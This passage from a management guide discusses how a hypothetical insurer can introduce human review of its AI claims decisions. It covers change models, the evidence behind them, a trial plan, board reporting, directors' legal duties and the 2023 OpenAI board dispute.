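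Scholars dispute how much of this is Lewin's. Cummings, Bridgman and Brown (2016), in *Unfreezing change as three steps*, argue that he never developed such a model and that it took form after his death. Burnes replies that the three labels renamed ideas Lewin had used since the 1920s. Lewin wanted planners to commit only to the first step and check its effect before taking the second, a useful point that the textbook version, three boxes in a row, leaves out.

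Kotter, a Harvard professor, drew his steps from watching companies try to change. In the current wording of Kotter's *The 8 Steps for Leading Change*, with the insurer's case added, they are:

1. **Create a sense of urgency.** Tell staff about the 7,500 wrong decisions a year.
2. **Build a guiding coalition.** Recruit committed people from claims, compliance and development.
3. **Form a strategic vision.** Describe how the company will handle a disputed claim in future.
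4. **Enlist a volunteer army.** Get large numbers of staff to want to help.
5. **Enable action by removing barriers.** Cut the quota.
6. **Generate short-term wins.** Publicise the first valid claim that a reviewer rescued.
7. **Sustain acceleration.** Use the early successes to change other systems and policies.
8. **Institute change.** Write careful review into job descriptions and managers' appraisals.

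Kotter's method assumes that people are complacent until an exciting goal, respected allies and visible success motivate them. It does not address the quota until step five, whereas Lewin would tackle it early. Kotter's firm, which sells certification in the method, calls it "the proven approach".

ADKAR stands for awareness, desire, knowledge, ability and reinforcement. Hiatt (2006), in *The Essence of ADKAR*, argues that organisations do not change, only the people in them, one at a time. Training slides from Prosci match each element to something a person would say: "I understand why" for awareness, "I have decided to" for desire, "I know how to" for knowledge, "I am able to" for ability and "I will continue to" for reinforcement. Hiatt insists that nobody can skip or reorder the elements, so the insurer would begin by finding the first one that each reviewer and manager lacks.

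ADKAR suits a reviewer who cannot recognise a bad decision. It is less useful for ten capable, willing reviewers whose manager keeps reversing their corrections, unless the insurer applies it to the manager first.

### What research supports

In *Successful Organizational Change*, Stouten, Rousseau and De Cremer (2018) compared seven popular methods, including these three, with the research literature. Apart from one critique of Kotter, they found no direct empirical study of any of the seven, so they broke the methods into separate prescriptions and looked for evidence on each. They used 82 articles from database searches back to 1990, along with reviews and general research on behaviour at work.

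Research supports diagnosing the problem but not creating a sense of urgency. Fear can make people rigid and avoidant, and people tend to reject impossible goals or cut corners to reach them. If the insurer ordered its reviewers to catch all 30 errors a day, they might start reversing sound decisions to be safe. Research also supports teaching people new skills and monitoring the change. Of the seven methods, only ADKAR gives learning its own step, and only the method by Michael Beer, also of Harvard, explicitly calls for monitoring.

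There is almost no systematic research on guiding coalitions, but that does not mean they are useless. Stouten and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which opinion leaders, trained to promote a change to their peers, did better than randomly selected employees given the same role. The insurer should probably recruit the reviewer whom the others already ask for advice, even if someone else is keener to volunteer. The evidence on short-term wins is mixed and depends on what the company counts as a win. Staff may care more about a rescued claim than about a financial saving.

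ADKAR's fixed order, in which people must want a change before they adopt it, looks doubtful. Employees who are committed to their organisation are very likely to follow a practice once it is routine, even if they did not support it at first. This only partly helps oversight, since a reviewer who follows the routine without believing in it may be rubber-stamping.

Much of this research measures commitment to a change or the uptake of a new practice, and a committed reviewer can still miss errors. Managers' experience is not a good substitute for research. Rousseau and ten Have (2022) compare a manager who oversees two or three changes a year with a surgeon who performs a dozen operations a week and learns far more reliably from them. Vendors' figures are even weaker evidence. Prosci's *The Real AI Challenge Isn't Technical*, a marketing page, claims that projects are seven times more likely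 to succeed with Prosci's methods, but companies that pay for such help may also be richer or better run.

### The claim that 70% of changes fail

People who sell or promote change management often claim that up to 70% of change programmes fail. Cloud Security Alliance's *Navigating the Human Factor* (2025), a guide to employees' resistance to AI, repeats the figure. Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five published sources of the figure and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. One was a *Harvard Business Review* article from 2000, in which Beer and Nitin Nohria called the 70% rate "the brutal fact" without giving data or a reference.

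The claim has persisted despite being debunked. Burnes and Jackson (2011) wrote in *Success and failure in organizational change*, published in the same journal and year as Hughes's paper, that there was "substantial evidence" for it. Hughes (2022) reports in *Reflections* that the editors of a 2021 special issue of another journal cited the 2011 paper as support for the view that most changes fail. Hughes asked for a correction, and the journal refused.

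None of this shows that most changes succeed. Whether a change counts as a success depends on who is asked, when, and which goal it is judged against, so a single rate covering mergers, office moves and AI oversight would mean little even with good data. The insurer should ignore the figure when a consultant quotes it, and should not use it to excuse a trial that went badly.

### The little evidence on AI oversight

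Most of the research behind these methods concerns other changes, such as restructurings, mergers and quality programmes in hospitals. Recent work on AI is mainly about getting people to use it. *A Framework for the Adoption and Integration of Generative AI* (2025) builds on Kotter's steps, and *From Challenge to Change* (2025) matches older change models to the problems of AI adoption. Prosci's *Release Comms* (2026) announces an AI edition of ADKAR for paying members, which also covers AI integration and lists 34 recommended practices and 53 common causes of trouble.

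Some hospital projects are closer to this case. *Utilization of Kotter's Stages and Statistical Process Control* describes how a children's intensive care unit used Kotter's stages to introduce routine screening for delirium, which, like claims review, is a check that busy staff have to keep doing. It calls for research into which change model works best where. *Applying Change Models and Methods During a Period of Vast Digital Transformation* reports that waiting times fell from hours to under four minutes between 2016 and 2019 at a Saudi hospital that used Kotter's steps to introduce electronic records. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of Kotter's steps from that of the new software or anything else that changed in those three years.

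The closest study of AI governance owes more to Lewin, who helped invent action research, in which people study a problem while trying to solve it. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, reduced the EU AI Act to 14 requirements. In a workshop, three small groups compared these with their current practice and proposed ways to meet them. The team then ranked the proposals by impact and effort.

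The developers favoured requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those that served verification as box-ticking. This is a problem for oversight, much of which is verification. The study had no comparison group, the company's products were not high-risk, and the participants built AI rather than reviewing its decisions. No published trial appears to have tested whether Lewin's, Kotter's or Prosci's method leads overseers to catch more errors.

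### Mandate, persuasion or trial

The branded methods differ so little that how the insurer introduces the change probably matters more. It can order everyone to follow a new rule from a set date, explain the rule and hear objections before making it binding, or try the new way of working in one team and let it spread.

A mandate protects every customer at once. Stouten and colleagues also report that people let go of old arrangements more readily when they see a change as inevitable. But a mandate works best on conduct that is easy to observe. If an executive orders that the claims system be changed to stop refusing a class of claims, it is easy to see whether the refusals have stopped, but it is harder to verify that a reviewer is paying attention.

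Some solid evidence supports persuasion. In research that the review cites, employees who received an explanation for a change were 43% less likely to retaliate against or resist it. But people felt more unfairly treated after an inadequate explanation than after none. Staff also have to trust management before they accept its reasons. The rule at the end is for people like the sales director with the automation bonus, whom no explanation is likely to persuade.

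Trials let doubters judge a change by its results. Employees with little commitment to the change can warm to it when they see peers making small improvements, and a trial exposes a bad form before 1,200 people have to use it. The drawback is that customers outside the trial go without its protection in the meantime.

| Condition | Mandate | Persuasion, then a rule | Trials that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
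| High risk | Strongest, for a simple safeguard | Too slow to be the only protection | Acceptable only behind a safeguard |
| Little time | Fast, if people already have the hours and tools | Workable if the reason is easy to demonstrate | One team can start at once, but coverage comes late |
| Low trust | Staff may comply only on paper | Weakest, because staff doubt the reasons | Strongest, because staff can see the results |

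These ratings are judgements from indirect evidence, and Stouten and colleagues found little research on how fast a change should go. When risk is high and trust is low, the insurer can mandate one narrow safeguard immediately, try out the harder work of careful review in one team, and make a general rule once it knows what the rule should require.

### Use the meetings and tools people already have

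*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The developers added its predictions to the dashboard that nurses already used to manage patient flow, and labelled them as AI-generated. The paper warns that uptake stays low when people have to log in to another system or remember to run a query. The same should hold for oversight, which people have even more reason to put off.

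Suppose the claims system refers 300 files a day and each reviewer gets 30, which allows 16 minutes per file in an eight-hour shift. If reviewers have to spend three minutes per file recording the reason for their decision on a separate form, each loses 90 minutes a day, leaving 13 minutes to review each file. Filling in a field on the existing claims screen, at 20 seconds per file, would take ten minutes a day.

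Adding oversight to an existing meeting takes less staff time than creating a new one. A new weekly hour for twelve people takes twelve working hours, while ten minutes of the existing claims meeting takes two. The manager who can change the quota also already attends that meeting. The item could get dropped from a crowded agenda, so it should come first and always include a decision on at least one disputed correction. Oversight can also be made too convenient, since a single "approve" button takes very little effort and invites people to approve without checking.

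### A 90-day plan for the insurer

The plan below follows Lewin's advice to check each step before taking the next. During the trial, five of the ten reviewers have a quota of 24 files a day instead of 30, which gives them 20 minutes for each file. A claims handler on loan from another team takes the 30 files a day that these five no longer review.

| Days | Work | Owner | Decision | Stopping condition |
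|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Set a temporary safeguard and find the hours for a trial | Chief operating officer | Which automated refusals must wait for a person's approval | If nobody will fund the hours, keep the safeguard and announce no trial |
| 11–25 | Re-examine recent files and interview people in every role | Head of compliance | Which obstacle to tackle first | If one class of claims shows a cluster of errors, suspend automated decisions in that class |
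| 26–35 | Add the reason field, teach the five reviewers and rehearse | Claims manager | Whether the team is ready | If files take longer than 20 minutes, fix the screen or the quota before starting |
| 36–70 | Run the trial with five reviewers drawn by lot | Claims manager | Each week, what to keep, alter or drop | If the backlog exceeds two days' work, or wrong reversals outnumber good corrections, pause |
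| 71–80 | Compare the trial group with the other five | Chief operating officer | Extend, redesign or abandon | If the share of errors corrected is not at least 10 points higher, do not extend |
| 81–90 | Issue the rule and prepare the second group | Head of claims | The date on which the rule binds each team | If a team lacks the hours, the tool or the practice, postpone its date |

For the comparison, experienced claims handlers could re-decide 600 random files from each group without seeing what the reviewer did. At 16 minutes a file, that is 320 hours of work. About 9% of referred files contain a wrong decision (27 of 300), so each sample should include about 54. Suppose that the trial group corrected 34 of its 54 and the other group 24, or 63% against 44%. The difference is about 19 points, with a standard error of

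√(0.63 × 0.37/54 + 0.44 × 0.56/54) ≈ 0.094

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from just above zero to about 37 points. Even a large improvement would be barely distinguishable from chance, and one unusually careful reviewer could account for much of it. If there were no real improvement, the trial would still pass the 10-point test about one time in seven. Passing is a good reason to extend the new way of working and keep auditing it, but it is far from proof of an improvement.

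Extending it also costs money. Each reviewer handles 24 files a day, so 300 files a day require 12.5 reviewers. The chief operating officer has to pay for two and a half more posts or find a safe way to refer fewer claims.

### Two common failures

The first mistake is to announce a policy before anyone has time to follow it. If the insurer's chief executive skips the plan and orders a written reason for every referred file from next Monday, on a separate form and with the quota still at 30, reviewers will lose three minutes of reading time per file and soon start pasting in the same sentence. If the chance that they properly examine a file drops from 0.8 to 0.65, the insurer will correct about 9 wrong decisions a day instead of 11, even though its records will show a reason for every file. The insurer should set the date of the rule only after the hours and the screen are in place.

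The second is to declare success after training. Attendance and use are easy to count, but neither shows whether anyone checked the AI's work. One success story on Prosci's marketing page, about a company with 1,200 employees, reports 80% "employee AI activation", which doesn't measure such checking. Hiatt himself warns that sending employees to a class is not the same as managing a change. Stouten and colleagues conclude from wider research that new behaviour needs ability, motivation and the opportunity to practise, and a course mainly supplies ability.

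Suppose the insurer's course raises the chance that a reviewer notices an error from 0.7 to 0.8, but the quota and the manager stay the same. The number of corrections that stand rises from about 11 a day to 12, and about 18 wrong decisions still go out each day. The insurer would find this out by auditing files a month after the course, when the reviewers are back under their usual quota.

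## Persuade the board to take on oversight

If the insurer extends its new way of reviewing claims, it will need two and a half more reviewers. The chief operating officer may prefer to spend the money elsewhere, and the chief executive may agree. Few of the directors will ever read a claim, but only they can overrule both executives, so someone has to persuade the board.

### What only a board can do

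Executives can do nearly everything that oversight requires, but they cannot hold the chief executive to a commitment. A chief executive can promise to suspend automated refusals if errors rise too far, then quietly drop the promise in the busiest month. If the board sets the limit, the chief executive has to ask the board for an exception.

A board can also demand evidence from people who report to the chief executive. The insurer's directors could meet privately with the head of compliance each quarter, which a claims manager couldn't arrange.

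The board also appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) covers 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. The directors thought that hitting targets for the return on AI made up 27% of a chief executive's performance evaluation; the chief executives put it at 35%. If careful review counts for nothing in the same evaluation, chief executives have a reason to put those targets ahead of it.

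Directors serve part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on what management gives them, as Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*. They therefore cannot do the daily work of oversight and will not notice when a reviewer stops reading the files, but they can insist that someone checks for this.

### Why boards hold back

Many directors doubt that their boards know enough about AI. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, published in September 2026, covered about 600 directors of American public companies. Asked to choose up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen, 71% chose AI. More than half thought that at least one colleague should leave the board. Of those, 39% cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% a year earlier. The 39% amounts to about a fifth of all the directors surveyed.

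Their recruiting does not match this worry. When they judge candidates, 81% consider fit with the board's culture very important, and only 27% say the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Some of the others may still consider expertise fairly important, and a board of narrow specialists would be a poor one. But a board that values cultural fit so highly is less likely to recruit someone who would ask why the insurer caught only 11 of its 30 daily errors.

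BCG found that 80% of directors said every new board member should have to show an understanding of how AI could reshape the industry, but this is a lower bar than specialised expertise and concerns business strategy more than control. Three-quarters of the directors also rated their own understanding of AI as equal to or better than their peers'.

Boards are generally willing to adopt AI. About 60% of the chief executives told BCG that their boards were rushing the company's AI transformation. Chief executives have an interest in saying so, since they may dislike being hurried by the boards that set their pay, but the directors' own answers also suggest impatience. Directors who were less sure of their knowledge were more likely to think that their company was moving too slowly, and those with a more permissive view of governance were the most frustrated with the pace. Anyone asking such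 a board to oversee AI may therefore have to temper some of its enthusiasm first.

Other directors assume that the matter is already in hand. Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, describes a survey by Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay and leadership. It found that 90% of directors thought responsibility for leading AI belonged with the most senior executives and the people who report to them. The executives themselves split four ways:

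- 32% named the senior executives as a group.
- 27% named individual business leaders.
- 22% named the level just below the senior executives.
- 17% named the heads of functions such as finance and legal.

All the directors considered the senior team cohesive, while only 66% of the executives did. These percentages are rough because Pearl Meyer surveyed only 108 directors and executives. The firm also sells advice on leadership teams, so it has an interest in the survey's finding that they need help. Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey, offered a more favorable interpretation, that executives care less about who owns AI because many of them are involved with it. This shared involvement may work well until a claim goes wrong.

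The last obstacle is directors' limited time. In a survey that Corporate Compliance Insights (2026) summarised, 47% of executives said that directors who sit on too many boards limit their board's effectiveness. Jaeger (2026), in *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, reports that boards expect their greatest challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other new technology, alongside many competing priorities. Their board papers may not help much either. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, reports separate PwC research in which boards had a low opinion of the information behind their AI strategy.

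A request to the board should be small and specific. Twenty minutes a quarter is easier to grant than a new "AI governance programme", and directors can ask how many errors reached customers without knowing how a model works.

### Incidents, returns and investors

An incident in the company's own files is probably the most persuasive thing to put in front of directors, because they cannot dismiss it as someone else's problem. Most large companies seem to have one. For IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 senior executives in September. They worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Some 80% said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year, and 40% of those reported a change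 to AI governance policy in response. As a share of the whole sample, that is

0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, or 32%

The other 48% had an incident that reached their leaders but reported no such change. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, cautions that IBM sells AI and consulting, that the figures are executives' own reports, and that a company with an unchanged policy may have retrained its staff or repaired the software. The question also combined boards with senior executives, so some of these incidents may never have reached a director.

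An incident may therefore get the board's attention without leading to a decision. IBM also found that 98% of the organisations had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% had a formal estimate, reviewed by the board, of what gaps in their AI governance could cost. The insurer's head of compliance should bring the board one wrongly refused claim, an estimate of how many others resemble it, and a proposed decision. Without a proposed decision, the directors will probably express concern and move on to the next item.

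The argument from business value appeals to more directors, but the evidence for it is poor. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) links regular board discussion of AI to significantly higher returns, based on a survey of 772 directors and executives (Protiviti, *AI Oversight*, 2026). As with Grant Thornton's growth figures, the link does not establish cause. It also concerns discussion of AI, which is different from oversight.

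This argument can backfire. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) compares S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2025. Those that invested more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat their sector's median shareholder return by 21%, while those that invested less fell 2% short of it. A director who hears this will want to buy more AI rather than hire more reviewers. The honest financial case for the insurer is narrower. Wrong decisions cost it money in appeals, complaints, overpayments and fines, and it can count these costs.

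Investors put conflicting pressures on boards. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders how to vote, said in its 2025 guidelines that it might recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI had materially harmed shareholders. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, more than a third of votes backed a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. But Gerut notes that investors rewarded companies such as Block, Meta and Oracle after they cited gains from AI as the reason for cutting jobs. Directors who follow the share price may give that reward more weight than the calls for oversight.

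### What the law demands of directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine their directors' duties. The duty of oversight is known as the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for overseeing serious legal and compliance risks, and to monitor it. Directors can breach the duty by having no such system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Shareholders enforce the duty through derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages.

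These suits are hard to win. William Allen, the judge who decided *Caremark*, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026). Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises companies, explains that the directors must have known they were failing in their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to apply the doctrine to ordinary business risks, which may include an AI system that overpays claims. *Caremark* is a better fit for a system that unlawfully refuses valid claims.

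The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how a board can fail to try to oversee a risk. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three customers, forced it to recall all its products and closed its factories for months. Shareholders alleged that increasingly serious food safety problems had come to light before the outbreak. According to Mondaq, there was no record that the board ever discussed them. Managers reported to the board on general "operational issues" and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety.

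The court allowed the suit to proceed but did not hold the directors liable. It reasoned that a board must at least try to set up a reasonable system of its own for monitoring "mission critical" risks. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations did not show that its board had such a system. Deciding claims is surely mission critical for an insurer. If an insurer's directors hear about AI errors only when the head of claims chooses to raise them, their position is uncomfortably close to that of Blue Bell's directors.

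In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to executives. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) concerned David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment. The court reasoned that boards depend on officers for timely information, so officers need an oversight duty too, generally within their own area. In March the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded once they learned of the problem (Goodwin, 2023). At the insurer, the January ruling gives the head of claims a personal reason to pass on bad news.

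After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed hundreds of people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the company's directors for neglecting safety. The court let the case proceed, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. Meanwhile, the board had created a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and managers had begun to present safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of another Boeing jet in mid-air. Shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

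The second Boeing ruling addresses a common fear among cautious directors that asking for bad news will make them liable for it. The shareholders argued that almost every report the board received about manufacturing risk was a red flag it had ignored. The judge refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, maintain working processes for escalating and fixing problems, and record their responses as they make them.

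Some oversight claims survive dismissal. Jenner & Block (2026) describes one from September 2025 over compliance failures at the drug maker Teligent. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes another over a board's alleged failure to respond to sexual misconduct. In July 2025 an oversight claim against directors and officers of Meta went to trial, and the parties settled on the second day. According to a post on Columbia Law School's blog, it may have been the first such trial for a public company director.

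*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk, and Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported in June that there had been no final decision. Shareholders have since filed related suits in federal court in California. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* covers one over the use of copyrighted works to develop AI, and Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* covers one that also includes claims about biometric data and misleading statements. Both suits accuse companies of breaking the law to build AI, so they may reveal little about how courts would treat a board that fails to supervise an AI system's decisions. *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Tian, 2026) argues that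 a board's deference to its chief executive could itself invite a suit, but the article is commentary and has no legal authority.

Liability is therefore a weak threat, as a director with a good lawyer will know. The cases are more useful as a model of minimum oversight, which consists of a named person responsible, regular reports that managers cannot choose to omit, and a recorded response to each warning. That minimum protects directors better than it protects customers, as at Boeing, where the board won its case but the door plug still blew out.

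### Which committee should do the work

PwC recommends that the full board oversee AI strategy and that each committee oversee the part closest to its existing work. For example, the audit committee would cover AI in risk management and financial reporting, and the compensation committee would cover its effects on jobs and incentives. But with this division, two committees could each assume that the other is handling a wrongly refused claim. Deloitte's *Board governance of human capital in the age of AI* reports that boards often oversee their workforce and their technology separately, and the insurer's ten reviewers fall under both.

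| Body | Main advantage | Main drawback | Job at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | It can set limits and remove the chief executive | It has little time for detail | Set the limits once a year and decide on any breach |
| Audit committee | It is used to testing evidence and meeting auditors alone | Financial reporting fills its agenda | Check that the figures are sound |
| Risk committee | It can weigh AI errors against other risks | AI can become one line in a long register | Read the quarterly report and question managers |
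| Technology committee | Its members may understand the system | It may become an advocate for the projects it follows | Advise, if one exists |

These are judgements, since nobody seems to have compared committees by the errors they uncover. The insurer would do best to use its risk committee rather than create a new one, because insurers usually have a risk committee and its members already think about rare, expensive failures. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, according to PwC, up from 15% in 2021. IBM found that 26% of the organisations in its sample had a board-level AI committee, though having one proves little about what it does. Boeing's safety committee is a better guide than either figure, because it had relevant expertise and received regular reports from management.

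### A one-page report for the insurer's board

A report to directors should make it hard for them to avoid a decision. The example below has five measures, each with a limit the board agreed beforehand and a decision that follows if the company crosses it. The first three values come from the assumptions already made about the insurer's claims system, and the last two are invented.

| Measure | This quarter | Limit | Decision if the company crosses the limit |
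|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that reach customers, per 1,000 claims | 19 | 25 | Suspend automated refusals in the worst class of claims |
| Share of errors in referred files that reviewers correct | 45% | At least 40%, two quarters running | Pay for more review time or let the system decide fewer claims |
| Share of corrections that managers overturn | 10% | 20% | Give disputes to someone outside the claims department |
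| Longest time for a serious incident to reach the board | 21 days | 5 days | Have the chief executive explain the delay, and change the policy or record why not |
| Times anyone bypassed a safeguard to launch or change a system | 1 | 0 | Halt that system until compliance has reviewed it |

One sample can supply the first two measures. Each quarter, experienced claims handlers re-decide 2,000 random claims blind, as in the trial. About 600 of these will be referred files, and the system will have made an error in about 54 of those. At 16 minutes a claim, the work takes 533 hours, or slightly more than one full-time post. The board should approve that cost along with the report. The handlers should answer to the head of compliance so that the claims department isn't checking its own work. The directors will also want an occasional outside check on the figures.

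The limits allow for chance. With 2,000 claims, the first measure has a margin of error of about 6 either way, so a true rate of 19 would rarely appear as more than 25. The second is less precise because it depends on only 54 errors. Its standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55/54) ≈ 0.068

If reviewers really correct 45% of the errors, the sample will still show less than 40% in nearly one in every four quarters. The limit requires two such quarters in a row because the chance of that is only about one in twenty. If the true share fell to 30%, two poor quarters in a row would follow about nine times in ten. Waiting for a second quarter reduces false alarms, but it also means the board takes six months to learn of a real decline.

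The limits also show what the board will tolerate. At 19 per 1,000, nearly 1,200 wrong decisions reach customers each quarter, so directors should not assume that a result within the limit is good. The board should lower the first limit and raise the second as review improves. It should also ask for both figures by class of claim, since a good average could hide a terrible record on, say, disability claims.

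In this hypothetical quarter, the company has crossed two limits. An incident took three weeks to reach the board, and somebody launched a system without a safeguard. The chief executive must explain the delay, and the company must stop the system. If the directors only "note" the report and let the system run, the staff who compiled it will learn that the board doesn't enforce its limits.

### When staff reject the board's authority

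A board can have full formal power and still be unable to use it. On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company, and its directors' duty was to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example.

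The decision lasted less than a week. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By 22 November Altman had a deal to return, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a board seat.

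People who were there disagree about why the board lost. One explanation is that it asked staff to accept a drastic decision without evidence. Toner said in a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information, given the board inaccurate accounts of safety processes, and left it to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors alleging a pattern of lying. Employees had not seen these accusations when they signed the letter. This fits Stouten and colleagues' finding that an inadequate explanation can feel less fair than none.

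Money could also explain why employees signed the letter. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the sale could have collapsed along with the company. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made leaving less risky. Many employees also trusted Altman, or did not want to be the colleague who refused to sign. The letter alone doesn't show why each person signed. A fuller explanation from the board would probably have won over some staff and given the directors more time, but the share sale and the job offer would still have been reasons to sign.

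The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the affair for a committee of the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it arose from a breakdown in trust, not from the concerns about safety and speed that outsiders often cite. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Toner's account suggests that trust and safety are hard to separate, since directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety either.

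Sterz and colleagues would say that the directors lacked causal power, because none of the people they needed treated their decision as final. An insurer's board is in a stronger position, since few insurers have another company ready to hire all their staff, as Microsoft was. Before it overrules or dismisses a popular chief executive, though, the board should still settle what it can tell employees on the first day, which senior managers will carry out the decision, and who will run the company the next morning.

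OpenAI has since rebuilt its board. In March 2024 Altman rejoined it along with three new directors, and the company announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Later that year the board formed a safety and security committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release. In October 2025 the company reorganised. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of a new public benefit corporation (a profit-making company with a stated public purpose) and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

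Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions for not objecting. On safety and security matters, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and the safety committee can halt a model's release. These rules give the board a clearer right to say no than it had in 2023. They do less to address why it lost then. Employees still hold shares whose value depends on the company's success, and rivals would still gladly hire them.

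## Secure commitment from executives and managers

OpenAI's directors failed in 2023 because the people they relied on would not carry out their decision. An insurer's board is unlikely to face a revolt, but its policies can still fail less visibly. The board sets a limit on wrong decisions, but the chief operating officer, the head of claims and the claims manager decide each week how much time the reviewers get. Nearly all of them will say they support oversight because saying so requires nothing of them, so what they give up for it is a better sign of commitment.

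### What commitment costs

The insurer can calculate how much staff and time its new way of reviewing claims requires. The lower quota requires two and a half more reviewers, and the quarterly audit takes 533 hours from experienced handlers whom the claims department would rather have working on claims. If the audit finds a cluster of errors a week before a new version of the system is due, the head of claims has to delay the launch and explain the delay to an angry sales director. Executives also have to follow the rules themselves. If the chief operating officer pastes customers' files into an unapproved chatbot to prepare for a meeting, staff will hear about it and stop taking the ban seriously.

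OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, or about one extra chip for every five running those models.

Many leaders are reluctant to pay for AI oversight. Deng and colleagues found that middle and senior leaders often give new posts to product development rather than responsible AI, and that startups find it hardest to support such work. In one study they reviewed, people at small firms understood why they should test their models for bias but had little time to do it because they were struggling to stay in business. A firm that cannot afford reviewers can still show commitment by letting its AI make fewer decisions.

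### What a sponsor does

A sponsor is the executive who backs a change with authority, money and personal conduct. At the insurer this should be the chief operating officer, who controls the budgets of both the reviewers and the department they slow down. Before the announcement, the sponsor budgets for extra posts and a lower quota. Afterwards, the sponsor attends the weekly claims meeting, settles disputed corrections, and puts their own favourite projects through the same review as everyone else's. Accepting a finding that costs money is probably the most persuasive thing the sponsor can do, because staff can see that nobody would do it for show.

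The sponsor also has to win over the claims manager, whom the reviewers see every day. If the chief operating officer emails everyone to praise careful review, but the manager still pins up a list each Friday ranking reviewers by speed, the reviewers will conclude that speed matters more.

One executive should hold this job, so that a reviewer whose correction the claims department has rejected knows whom to call. Shared leadership may suit much other AI work. In the Conference Board survey that Sugue reported, only 5% of leaders thought a traditional leader-centred model best suited the AI era, while 36% preferred a hybrid and 30% wanted leadership spread across levels and roles.

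### Targets for AI use can defeat oversight

An executive can believe in oversight and still earn more by weakening it. The chief executives in BCG's survey thought targets for the return on AI made up 35% of their performance evaluation, and such targets tend to spread down the company. If the insurer's chief operating officer has to raise the share of claims decided without a person from 70% to 80%, the easiest way is to cut referrals from 300 a day to 200.

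If the system drops referrals without regard to which decisions are wrong, 18 of the 30 daily errors will reach a reviewer instead of 27. If the other steps stay the same, the number of corrections that stand will fall from 11 a day to 7. Having more time for each file should help reviewers, but even if it raised the chance that they examine a file from 0.8 to 0.95 and the chance that they notice an error from 0.7 to 0.8, only about 10 corrections a day would stand. In practice, the company would probably cut reviewers instead of giving them more time.

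The target also discourages the safest response to a bad audit finding. If the audit finds that the system is mishandling a class of 50 claims a day, suspending automated decisions in that class would lower the automated share to 65% and move the executive further from the bonus.

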